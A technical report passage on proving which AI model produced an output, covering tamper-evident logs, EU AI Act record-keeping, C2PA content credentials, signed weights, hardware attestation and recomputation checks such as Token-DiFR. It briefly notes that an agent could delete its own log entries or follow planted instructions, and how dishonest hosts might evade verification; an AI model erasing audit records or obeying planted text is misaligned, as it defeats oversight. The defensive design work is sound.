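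Transparency.dev had 15 witness devices with trusted custodians, but a single team was responsible for all of them, so they were not 15 fully independent witnesses. Witnesses also don't read the entries, so someone else has to monitor the log. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* compares a log that nobody monitors to backups that nobody restores. For AI receipts, the customer is the natural monitor, because only the customer can recognise a call on its account that it never made.

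Many agents can run commands and change files on the machine that stores their own log. An agent could therefore delete entries through a careless clean-up command or by following instructions planted in a document. The firm should record calls at a gateway between the agent and the provider, using a signing key and storage that the agent has no permission to access. Mih (2026) proposes that the operator keep the log locally and send signed summaries of its state to an outside witness. Entries written since the last summary remain exposed, so a firm that sends one every minute risks about a minute of records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* extends such records to chains of several agents.

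### How long the law requires, and allows

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the "provider", the company that puts such a system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The provider may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

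None of these duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, the purchasing firm would probably have no duty to log, since ordering bearings is not among the Act's high-risk uses. Article 12 also does not mention hashes, signatures or weights, and a plain text file could arguably satisfy it, although Sharif presents both of his formats as ways to meet the Act's record-keeping rules. Six months is also short for a payment dispute, because the time limit for a contract claim is usually several years.

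However, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need them. It also lets people ask for erasure, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies only where data protection law does not require otherwise. Supplier emails are full of names and phone numbers, and erasing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log's proofs.

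The usual approach is to keep the text in ordinary storage and put only a hash in the log. Valsorda points out that a plain hash is not enough for email addresses, because anyone can hash likely addresses until one matches. The same attack works on account numbers and on short answers such as "approved". Valsorda's solution is a keyed hash that only the operator can compute. If a user asks for deletion, the operator stops giving out the value that links the user to the log entries, and the entries remain in the log.

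An AI log could do something similar by joining a secret random number to each piece of text before hashing it. If the firm later deletes both the text and the number, nobody can use the remaining hash to recover the text. Regulators may not all regard that hash as anonymous, however. Deletion also destroys evidence, so the software should hash each field separately. The firm could then erase a contact's name and still prove what the account number was.

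### Keeping old signatures convincing

Problems with keys usually arise before problems with algorithms. Sharif's format lets the provider remove an old key from its public list 30 days after replacing it, after which only the provider's archive has a copy. In Flores's format, reporting a key as stolen invalidates every seal ever made with it, and Flores concedes that an outsider cannot tell a real theft from one the provider claims for its own convenience. He advises anyone who may need a seal later to save the result of checking it and the list of keys used for the check. An independent timestamp on these records would add proof that the seal existed before the provider reported the theft.

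Algorithms also weaken. Sharif's signatures use ECDSA P-256 and Flores's use Ed25519, and someone with a large quantum computer could forge both. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published by Anthropic (2026) on 5 December, describes a nearer problem. While testing unreleased models, the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They see no immediate threat to the public but plan to move their own systems to post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses do not affect, by the first half of 2027. Three days earlier, in the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), they had joined Amazon, Apple, Google and three other companies in backing a faster switch.

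The companies do not disclose which algorithms are affected, the methods they used, or the exact dates of discovery. A log keeper therefore cannot tell whether ECDSA or Ed25519 is affected, or whether the problem concerns signatures at all. An outsider also cannot work out the date after which a signature might be a forgery.

The post-quantum standard SLH-DSA provides some indirect reassurance about logs, because it builds its signatures from hash functions such as SHA-256 and a general break of SHA-256 would have affected it. But unlike SLH-DSA, a Merkle tree depends on collision resistance, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash.

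Archivists of digital records already have a remedy, standardised by the IETF in 2007 as Evidence Record Syntax. Before an algorithm fails, the keeper gathers the receipt, its signature, the public key and any earlier timestamps, and has a service that uses a stronger algorithm timestamp them all together. If the old signature later becomes easy to forge, the new timestamp still shows that the old one existed beforehand. In a Merkle log, one new timestamp on the tree head covers all 1,048,576 entries. This saves a lot of space, because a signature under ML-DSA, another post-quantum standard, takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for Ed25519.

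If the hash function is weakening, a new timestamp on the old tree head is not enough. The keeper has to hash the original records again with a stronger function and have the new result timestamped before the old function fails. Anyone who kept only the hashes cannot do this. Delaying a timestamp also gives a possible forger more time, because a timestamp obtained today for a receipt dated June 2026 proves only that the receipt existed today.

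## Attach signed content credentials

Most receipt formats for AI text are still drafts, but companies already attach signed statements to many of the images and documents their models produce. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group with more than 500 members, according to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The signed metadata, which C2PA calls a content credential, normally sits inside the file, so anyone who receives the file can check it without access to a log.

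This standard works poorly for plain text like the bank message in the purchasing case. Suppose instead that the agent had used the provider's file tool to create a one-page PDF letter with the new bank details, and had attached it to its email.

### What a credential contains

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) describes the parts of a credential under version 2.4 of the specification. An assertion is a single statement about the file, such as when the software created it. A claim lists the assertions with a hash of each one, and the signer digitally signs the claim. The assertions, claim and signature form a manifest. A file can have several manifests, which are kept in a container called the manifest store.

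Actions and ingredients are the assertions that describe a file's history. An action is a step such as creating, opening or editing the file, and the first action in every manifest must be "created" or "opened". An ingredient is a file or piece of data that went into the result. If a clerk at the firm opened the letter in an editor that supports C2PA and rewrote a sentence, the editor would add a second manifest that lists the provider's version as the parent ingredient and marks the edit as made by a human.

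With both manifests in the store, the supplier would have something close to a chain of custody. But an editor that does not support C2PA adds no entry, and a later signer may replace the older manifests with its own short summary. The supplier would then have to rely only on that signer's account of what the provider did.

An action can also mark which part of a document it affected. In one of C2PA's examples, a signed entry records that an AI tool wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF's first section. If the PDF's file structure doesn't identify paragraphs, the entry gives a page number and a rectangle on the page. Such an entry would bear directly on the supplier's suspicion that a person wrote the bank paragraph, but tools may leave it out.

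### Hard and soft bindings

A hard binding ties the manifest to the exact file through a hash of the file's bytes. Every standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding. A soft binding uses a watermark or a content fingerprint, which is a value computed from the content that stays nearly the same after small changes. C2PA recommends soft bindings for recovering a credential that has been separated from its file.

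If a thief changed one digit of the account number in the letter, the hard binding would fail, but the soft binding would probably still match and lead the supplier to the original letter's credential. That credential may not contain the original text, so the supplier would need a copy of the original letter to see that a digit had changed.

### Signing and checking the letter

The provider's software could sign the PDF in six steps:

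1. It writes the PDF and leaves an empty space for the manifest store. Say the file is 84,000 bytes long and the space takes up 12,000 of them.
2. It writes the assertions, including a "created" action with the time, the name of the tool and a code for content made entirely by AI.
3. It hashes the other 72,000 bytes and stores the result as the hard binding. It skips the reserved space because a file cannot contain a hash of itself.
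4. It puts the hashes of all the assertions into the claim and signs the claim with the provider's private key.
5. It asks an independent service to timestamp the signature, and adds the timestamp and the provider's certificate.
6. It places the finished manifest store in the reserved space.

The supplier's software then runs the checks in roughly the order given in version 2.0 of C2PA's *Content Credentials*. It finds the newest manifest and its claim, checks the signature and the timestamp, and looks up whether anyone has revoked the certificate. It then hashes each assertion and compares the results with the claim, does the same for any ingredients that have manifests, and finally hashes the 72,000 bytes of the letter.

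If somebody changed the account number, the last check fails. If somebody changed the model's name in an assertion, that assertion no longer matches the claim. If a thief wrote a new letter and copied the provider's manifest into it, the hard binding would not match the new bytes. But if a thief discards the manifest and signs a new one with a different key, every hash and signature is correct, and the supplier can detect the forgery only from the certificate.

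### Certificates and the trust list

A certificate is a signed file in which a certification authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular organisation. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities it accepts, and checking software traces the certificate back to one of them. C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, bases all trust decisions on the signer's identity.

C2PA also runs a conformance programme, which tests whether products create and read credentials as the specification requires. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* describes a public directory of the products that have passed. The programme replaced a looser arrangement that used an interim trust list. Quinn (2025) explains that C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026 but still recognise the certificates already on it until they expire, so for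 some years legitimate files will carry certificates from either list.

OpenAI's *Content provenance* lists four possible states for an image's manifest: trusted, valid, invalid and not present. In C2PA's terms, a valid manifest passes the technical checks, and a trusted one also has a certificate that leads back to the trust list. OpenAI's checking service reports the company's own credential as "detected" in either state, provided the manifest names OpenAI as issuer and includes an AI-generation action. Anyone can make a certificate with OpenAI's name on it, so an examiner should rely on the result only if the state is "trusted".

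### Which fields name the model

The standard allows credentials to include nearly everything in the checklist for an attribution claim but requires very little of it. The table is based on C2PA's July 2026 paper and, for the weights, on C2PA's older guidance for AI developers.

| Detail | Where the signer can put it | Required for a new AI-generated file? |
|---|---|---|
| That AI generated the file | Source type of the "created" action | Yes |
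| Time of creation | "Created" action | Yes |
| Name of the AI tool or system | "Created" action | Yes |
| Type of model | AI disclosure assertion | Only if the signer includes this assertion |
| Model name | AI disclosure assertion | No |
| Model version | Model name or identifier in the AI disclosure | No |
| Degree of human oversight | AI disclosure assertion | No |
| Prompt and other inputs | Ingredients marked as inputs | No |
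| Seed and sampling settings | Ingredient containing a small data file | No |
| Hash of the weights | The model's own credential, added as an ingredient | No |

The AI disclosure assertion is the natural place to identify a model, but the assertion is optional, and its only mandatory field is the type of model. In one of C2PA's examples, that field contains "diffusion", the technique behind many image generators. In another, it contains a code for Hugging Face's Transformers, a software library that runs many thousands of different models. A provider could meet the requirement with either entry and leave the supplier unable to tell one model from another.

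The required tool name doesn't necessarily identify the model either. It could be the name of a chat product, and one product name can cover several models, as the "GPT-6" menu entry shows. OpenAI's sample result has a field for the model, but the entry, "gpt-image", gives only a family and no version. If the purchasing firm received a letter with a similar entry, it could show which company's service produced the letter but couldn't pursue its complaint about a cheaper model from the same family.

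A provider could easily disclose more. C2PA's example settings file for an image generator contains four values, including the random seed and the number of processing steps. A language model's provider could use the same kind of file to record the temperature, numerical precision and software build. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, written for an earlier version of the standard, also suggests including the model's credential as an ingredient. That credential would contain a hash of the model file, which would tie the letter to a particular set of weights.

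The specification also separates assertions that the signer created from those it gathered from elsewhere, and the signer vouches only for those it created. This matters if the firm's own document software signs the letter, because the software can record which model it requested but has to take the name of the model that answered from the provider's reply.

### What the standard offers for plain text

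Unlike a PDF, an ordinary text message has no room for hidden metadata. Version 2.4 offers three ways around this, and *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all of them. Source code and similar files can carry the manifest in a comment block, and web pages can carry it in a script or link element. Any other text carries it as invisible characters within the text itself.

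The invisible characters are Unicode variation selectors, which normally select a particular form of the character before them. Unicode has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. Most take up four bytes, so a manifest of 10,000 bytes would add 10,000 invisible characters and about 39 kilobytes to the email. The visible text of the 400-token bank message takes up less than two kilobytes.

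The method is attractive because the characters can survive copying and pasting. However, any program that cleans up unusual characters will delete the credential. Security filters have good reason to remove them, because attackers can use the same characters to hide instructions from human readers. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation for another software library, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other embedding is feasible. In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) brought the scheme to the attention of the committee that maintains Unicode but recommended no action.

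A provider can also leave the text unchanged and store the manifest in a separate file or an online repository, as C2PA describes for formats that cannot hold a manifest. For the bank message, this separate manifest would be much like one of Flores's or Sharif's receipts.

### Who attaches credentials now

OpenAI began adding credentials to images from its DALL·E 3 model in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company joined the conformance programme in May 2026 and added SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images. A watermark gives less detail than a credential but is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI's public checking page now accepts images, audio files and PDFs, so the supplier could upload the letter there if OpenAI were the provider. OpenAI limits text checks to organisations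 it has approved.

Claude attaches credentials to supported file types such as PNG, JPEG and SVG images. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free checker that runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that text watermarks apply on all the major cloud platforms, but files get credentials only on platforms with Claude's file-generation tools. Anthropic lists its service on Amazon's cloud and Microsoft Foundry among those platforms, but not Google Cloud.

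Microsoft has a harder problem because people keep editing Office documents, often several at a time. Microsoft (2026) uses three kinds of marks:

- A C2PA credential goes on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that its Copilot assistant creates, but the standard does not yet support Office editing and co-authoring, so the manifest may disappear when somebody edits the file.
- An Office provenance marker, an identifying code in the file's metadata, stays through editing in Microsoft's own apps.
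- A watermark in the wording travels with text that an AI model generates.

The marker that best survives editing also carries the least information. It shows that somebody created or edited the file in a version of Office with AI features, and Microsoft warns that it does not mean AI wrote any specific content. If the firm had received the letter as a Word file and corrected the date, it might have replaced a signed statement about the letter's origin with a code that millions of ordinary documents could share.

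### The EU Code of Practice

Much of this work is a response to European law. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Code, published in June, is a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission lists 103 organisations that had signed the section for providers by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 writes much like Claude, was not on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty but must show compliance in other ways.

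The Code, drafted by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, calls for both signed, timestamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark wherever a format can carry metadata. PDFs, Word documents and HTML files all count as such formats. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the Code's description of signed metadata. Free-form text needs only a watermark, and very short text needs no mark.

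The drafters justify their rule by saying that free-form text "cannot transport metadata", which seems to conflict with C2PA's use of invisible characters to carry it. The rule still makes sense because these characters are easily lost. The bank message is 400 tokens long, above the 200-token length at which the Code expects a watermark even though detection may be less reliable. The PDF letter would need both metadata and a watermark.

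The Code is mainly about whether AI produced something, and is much less useful for identifying the model. The metadata must record that the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The drafters encourage signatories to add the system's name, the company's name and the time, but merely permit them to add the model's identifier and version number. A provider can therefore follow the Code in full without recording which model produced the content, a detail necessary for every attribution claim.

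Logging is also optional, and a provider that chooses it may log only outputs. The Code doesn't require providers to keep prompts, and it lets deployers and other users control what the provider logs and for how long. These limits protect privacy, but they also mean that an investigator can't count on a provider's compliance log to show where the account number came from.

Two of the Code's rules on detection would help the supplier more. Signatories must offer a way to check for their marks, usually for free, and must provide a digitally signed copy of the result on request. The copy must include a hash of the content, the checking service's identity and the time, so the supplier could file it with the letter. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still read the old marks. If the company closes, it must hand the detector to the authorities.

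The remaining difficulty is knowing which company's detector to use. Any C2PA-aware tool can read any company's credentials, but watermark detectors generally work only on one company's marks. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors. They can adopt a common method for querying one another's detectors, add a public signpost to the content that shows which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use another solution that works about as well.

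### What Nikon's revoked certificates show about a valid signature

When every check succeeds, the supplier knows that the holder of a particular key made a particular statement about these exact bytes before the time on the timestamp. The checks don't establish whether the statement is true. Adobe, one of C2PA's founders, advises users to trust the information in a credential as much as they would trust the app or device that recorded it.

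In August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines a new shot with an image already on the memory card. The camera signed the combined picture without checking where the earlier image came from. Horshack used this to get a genuine Nikon signature on a picture the camera had not taken, and later on an AI-generated one. In September, Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued.

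The camera's software had signed something false, even though the signature was correct, the hash matched the file, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Revocation could not separate the fake pictures from the genuine ones because both had been signed with the same keys. Earlier fakes with a timestamp still pass if the revocation takes effect only from the day it is announced, and backdating it to the first day of the service makes every honest photographer's pictures fail too.

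AI companies' file tools can produce a similar result without any flaw in the software. Anthropic points out that people use Claude to proofread, translate and convert files, and that the output can carry a Claude mark even if the words came from somewhere else. A thief could write the bank letter by hand and ask Claude to turn it into a tidy image. The credential would be valid and accurate, since Anthropic's wording is that Claude "may have" made or processed the file. But a supplier would be wrong to read it as proof that Claude chose the account number.

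A false model name in the AI disclosure would be the closest parallel to Nikon's case, and a credential is no better than a receipt at exposing one. The conformance programme tests how products behave, which makes careless errors of this kind less likely, but it doesn't check which weights ran when the provider generated the letter.

### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human-rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, took part in C2PA's work on possible harms. It warns that somebody who films police violence could be in danger if the file reveals who held the camera, or where and when they filmed. WITNESS argues that provenance data should describe how people made media and need not reveal who they are. It also worries that governments could make identification compulsory, and that audiences will come to distrust any file without a credential, including files from people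 who left it out for their safety.

C2PA replies that creators control what they disclose. The standard does not require the name of the person who made a file, and software can later redact some assertions, leaving a visible sign that something is missing. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* includes a chapter on how the coalition moved personal identity from its core specification to a separate project.

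That is a good answer to a complaint about the file format, but WITNESS mostly worries about the people who decide how to use it. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that its specifications do not define how anyone implements them. An app maker could switch on an optional field by default, or a government could require it by law, without violating the standard. Opting out also offers little protection if viewers treat a missing credential as a sign of fraud.

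The objection is weaker for most AI outputs, because the signer is a company and the credential need not mention the user. Anthropic's credential contains no identifying information about the user, and OpenAI tells people not to infer a prompt, an account or an individual creator from a result. The risk returns if a provider adds the inputs an investigator would want. C2PA warns that prompts can contain personal data and advises signers to get the author's consent before embedding them. In the purchasing case, a credential inside the PDF would carry the supplier's emails to everyone who later received the letter.

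The provider could avoid this by embedding only a hash of the input combined with a secret random number, as in the privacy-friendly logs. If a dispute arose, the firm would show the input and the number to an examiner.

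## Prove which model ran: signed weights, hardware attestation and recomputation

The purchasing firm suspects that its provider ran a cheaper model than the one it charged for. A receipt or content credential cannot settle this, because the provider fills in the model's name. The provider may lie, but it may also make an honest mistake. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) notes that some hosts of the open-weight model Kimi K2 scored only 61% to 72% for similarity to a reference copy in how they called tools. It also describes a bug at Anthropic that put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts and went unnoticed for weeks. A receipt for those replies would have named the right model without revealing the bug.

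An outsider who wants to check the name can look for evidence in the weights file, in the machine or in the calculation itself.

### Signed weights

A version name identifies a specific model only once someone ties it to particular files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains how to do that. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The developer's software hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who downloads the model can then check the signature, hash their copies of the files and compare the results with the manifest. The manifest can also include a root hash, a single value that represents the whole model. A receipt containing this hash identifies the model far more precisely than a product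 name does.

CoSAI recommends a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The format accepts ordinary certificates as well as Sigstore, a set of free tools that ties a short-lived certificate to the developer's existing login, so the developer has no long-lived key to lose. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log. Google released the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025 with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. It argues that the log stops anyone from giving different users different files under one name, but that holds only if somebody compares the versions of the log that different users see. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025.

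Signing a model takes little time. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each is 140 gigabytes, which a computer that hashes 2 gigabytes a second can process in 70 seconds. CoSAI advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could alter the files between training and publication, and advises users to check the signature again just before they load the model into memory. Users still have to trust the developer, and Google's assurances assume that nobody has compromised the machines that trained the model.

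The signed files are often not the ones people run. Many users of open-weight models download quantised copies, usually made by a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of these copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. None included enough information for an outsider to redo the quantisation from the original weights and be sure of getting the same bytes, partly because the file format has no field for the software environment.

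That failure comes more from record-keeping than from computing. Liu and Tsai tested four collections that did disclose their main inputs, and could not reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published information. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting that affects rounding and the number of bits used for each part of the model, seven of eight quantised files came out identical on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. Fixing the compiler setting produced the same file on every platform they tested and made the model's predictions only 0.06% worse by the usual measure.

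A simpler idea is for whoever quantised the model to sign the result. Liu and Tsai object that a dishonest party can also validly sign a sabotaged file, so the signature shows who made the file but not that it came from the original. Accepting an approximate match doesn't solve this either. In their tests, scattered changes to up to 0.2% of the weights could go undetected within the ordinary variation between machines, and the statistical test missed a targeted edit entirely.

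A more basic limit for a hosted model like the purchasing firm's is that the signature doesn't record which file was in memory when the model produced the bank message. The provider can sign the expensive model, publish its hash and answer requests with the cheap one. The hash is still useful because a developer can publish it without revealing the weights, and every other method needs something fixed to compare against.

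### Hardware attestation

An attestation is a signed report, usually rooted in hardware, of what software and model a machine was running. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's overview of the subject, defines three roles. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares this evidence with the values it expects, and the relying party uses the result to decide what to trust. In the purchasing case, the provider's server would be the attester, an independent auditor could act as verifier, and the firm and the supplier would be relying parties.

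Someone, usually the chip maker, also has to vouch for the hardware, and someone has to supply the correct hashes. The developer's signed manifest can provide the hashes for the weights.

The server gathers its evidence as it starts up, through a process called measured boot. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then hashes the operating system's kernel before starting it. Each program therefore hashes the next one, never itself, and the bootloader must not be able to alter the hash that the earlier code made of it. Birkholz and colleagues note that the chain can continue from the kernel to an application. For an AI service, it would have to continue further, and the serving software would hash the weights as it loads them.

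Many systems add a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or change. The hardware signs a report on the code inside. If the purchasing firm's provider used one, a request could go as follows:

1. The firm sends a new random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
2. The server's hardware signs a report that contains this number, the hashes of the software and the weights, and a public key whose private half never leaves the protected environment.
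3. The auditor checks the chip maker's certificate and compares every hash with the expected value.
4. The firm sends its request, and the software inside the environment signs the reply together with a hash of the request.

Without the last step, a provider could keep one compliant server for inspections and answer customers from another. The signed reply is a receipt whose signing key is held by known software instead of the provider's staff.

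Large models complicate attestation because they run on several graphics processors (GPUs) or several machines at once. Birkholz and colleagues call such an arrangement a composite device and give the example of a large network router with many slots. Each part produces its own evidence, and a lead attester collects it and describes how the parts fit together. If even one GPU in an AI service went unmeasured, part of the model could run with different weights undetected.

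*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites an overhead of about 20% for a trusted execution environment on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, but treats limited hardware support as the larger obstacle. Only certain NVIDIA GPUs offer such an environment, and a provider that uses Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips might have to redesign its systems at great cost.

Some companies already run attested inference for consumers. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp, the user's device checks an attestation before sending any data. Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. All three are designed to protect privacy by limiting who can see a request. A user who wanted evidence about a particular reply would also need a signature on it.

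A hash of the serving software means little unless someone has read the source code and confirmed that it produces that hash. If the approved program can load a second, cheaper model on command, every check will succeed even when that model answers. Nikon's camera failed in a similar way, because its software was faulty even though its keys were genuine. Researchers have also undermined some of these environments using physical access, which a provider has to its own servers.

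### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Recomputation means running the claimed model again on the same input and comparing the results. This is difficult because even honest runs can differ. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab gave Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times. The software always chose the most likely token instead of sampling at random, yet the runs produced 80 distinct outputs.

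The runs round differently because the server's load changes the size of each batch, the group of requests it processes together. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's argument that these changes matter more than GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order. Software can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), the lab's version reduces a server's throughput by about 20%, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own.

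Cankaya instead proposes leaving the service unchanged and recording the batch size, which adds one number per step. In tests on several model families, two runs matched bit for bit whenever they had the same GPU model, software versions, quantisation format, batch size and division of work between GPUs. The one exception was software for some quantised models that adds partial results in whatever order they arrive. The same quantised model gave repeatable results with different software.

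The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments. Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. When those parts have limited capacity, one customer's tokens can affect how another customer's tokens are routed. An investigator would then also need the other customers' requests, which a provider could hardly hand over.

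The verifier does not need to own the same hardware. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four NVIDIA GPU models bit for bit. It has handled a complete pass through a model with 4 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. If the approach scales, rounding errors would become useful evidence, because an exact match would confirm the GPU model and most of the software as well as the weights. The verifier would also no longer have to allow for small numerical differences, which a dishonest provider could exploit.

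### Comparing tokens under a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues expect that exact matching will often be impractical, since real services mix GPU types and custom software. Their method, Token-DiFR (short for "divergence from reference"), tolerates small differences but removes the random ones. It relies on the way most serving software draws a token. The software uses the seed to generate a random number $g_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, multiplies it by the temperature $T$, adds the token's score $z_i$ and takes the highest total:

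$$t = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The random numbers follow a distribution under which each token is chosen with exactly the probability the model gives it. Anyone with the seed can regenerate the same numbers, so two honest runs can differ only through rounding errors in the scores.

The verifier feeds the input and the provider's output into a trusted copy of the model. Because the output already exists, the model can process all of it in parallel, which is often three to five times as fast as generating it. At each position the verifier works out which token $\hat{t}$ should have won and how far the provider's token $t^*$ fell short:

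$$\delta = (z_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (z_{t^*} + T g_{t^*})$$

The four-token vocabulary from the start of this report has scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 at temperature 1. If the seed gives the random numbers 0.20, 1.34, −0.40 and 0.90, the totals are 2.70, 2.69, 0.60 and −0.10, so the provider should return the first token. If it returned the second token instead, $\delta$ is 0.01, which a rounding error could explain, but if it returned the fourth, $\delta$ is 2.80, which is too large for any plausible rounding error.

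In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Even a quantised model produces the expected token most of the time, so the verifier caps extreme values of $\delta$ and averages over many tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report results as an AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a misconfigured service scores worse than a batch from an honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights with 300 tokens was 0.9993.

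That figure sets no limit on false alarms. The table gives the same model's results when the false-positive rate must stay below 1%. The second column of results is for the KV cache, the memory where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens.

| Tokens checked | Weights cut to 4 bits | KV cache cut to 8 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
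| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The bank message has 400 tokens, so it would probably be long enough to expose a 4-bit copy but far too short to expose an 8-bit cache. In this setting, where the honest runs came from different GPU types, the method did not detect the small temperature change at all. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

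A smaller model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy of the correct one. Guo and colleagues compared the token probabilities at each step with those of a full-precision reference for LLaMA3-70B. The total variation distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps in honest runs, 1.7% of steps with 8-bit arithmetic, and 11% of steps when they substituted the much smaller LLaMA3-8B.

The seed also makes the check harder to fool. Without it, a verifier can still measure how probable the output is under the claimed model. But Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit copy until its outputs were, on average, as probable as the real model's. The probability test then did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still detected the copy.

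In the purchasing case, the same comparison could test the provider's account. $\delta$ should stay close to zero throughout if the model wrote the bank paragraph after reading the saved input, but jump where the paragraph begins if somebody at the provider inserted it afterwards. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed samples of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. But it would miss an inserted paragraph, because a provider can run the genuine model over any text and record the resulting internal values. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a match shows only that the model *could* have processed the text.

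Token-DiFR needs the weights, the full input, the seed and the provider's exact sampling procedure. At temperature zero the seed isn't needed, so anyone can spot-check a host of an open-weight model. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two were consistent with the precision they advertised. The other three diverged more, but two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. A mismatch therefore shows that some condition differed, but not which one. A dishonest host could also evade this check by running the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

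### When the weights are secret

The purchasing firm cannot rerun a closed model itself. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system called AFTUNE, which does the rerun on the provider's premises inside a trusted execution environment. The environment in their tests had only 16 gigabytes of memory, so AFTUNE checks the model in blocks of neighbouring layers, the successive stages of the model's computation.

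The provider first publishes a hash of the weights. For each request, its ordinary GPUs run the whole model and save the values that pass from one block to the next. The provider sends the customer hashes of those values, and the customer later picks a block to check. The protected environment loads that block's weights and saved input, checks them against the hashes, recomputes the block's output and compares it with the saved output. Since each block's output is the next block's input, the checks form a chain from the customer's prompt to the result.

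For models with 8 and 14 billion weights, the recording slowed inference by 4% to 15% and used less than 4 megabytes per request. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds. A provider that replaced the whole model would fail a check on almost any block, but if it altered only one block out of eight, a single random check would miss the change seven times out of eight.

The weakness of this check is its tolerance for rounding errors. Jin and colleagues found that with 16-bit arithmetic, honest rounding errors were about as large as some deliberate changes that alter the model's output, so no threshold could separate the two. Errors with 32-bit arithmetic were a thousand to ten thousand times smaller, and they treat 32 bits as the minimum. Commercial services generally use fewer bits, so a provider would have to either run a slower service or offer a check that some deliberate changes could pass. An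 attacker would have little time to calculate such a change while a customer waits for an answer, but Jin and colleagues do not count that as a guarantee. Cankaya's emulator might also avoid this problem by allowing an exact match, which needs no tolerance.

A zero-knowledge proof does not require trusted hardware. The provider publishes a cryptographic commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash. It then computes a proof that a given output follows from those weights and a given input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

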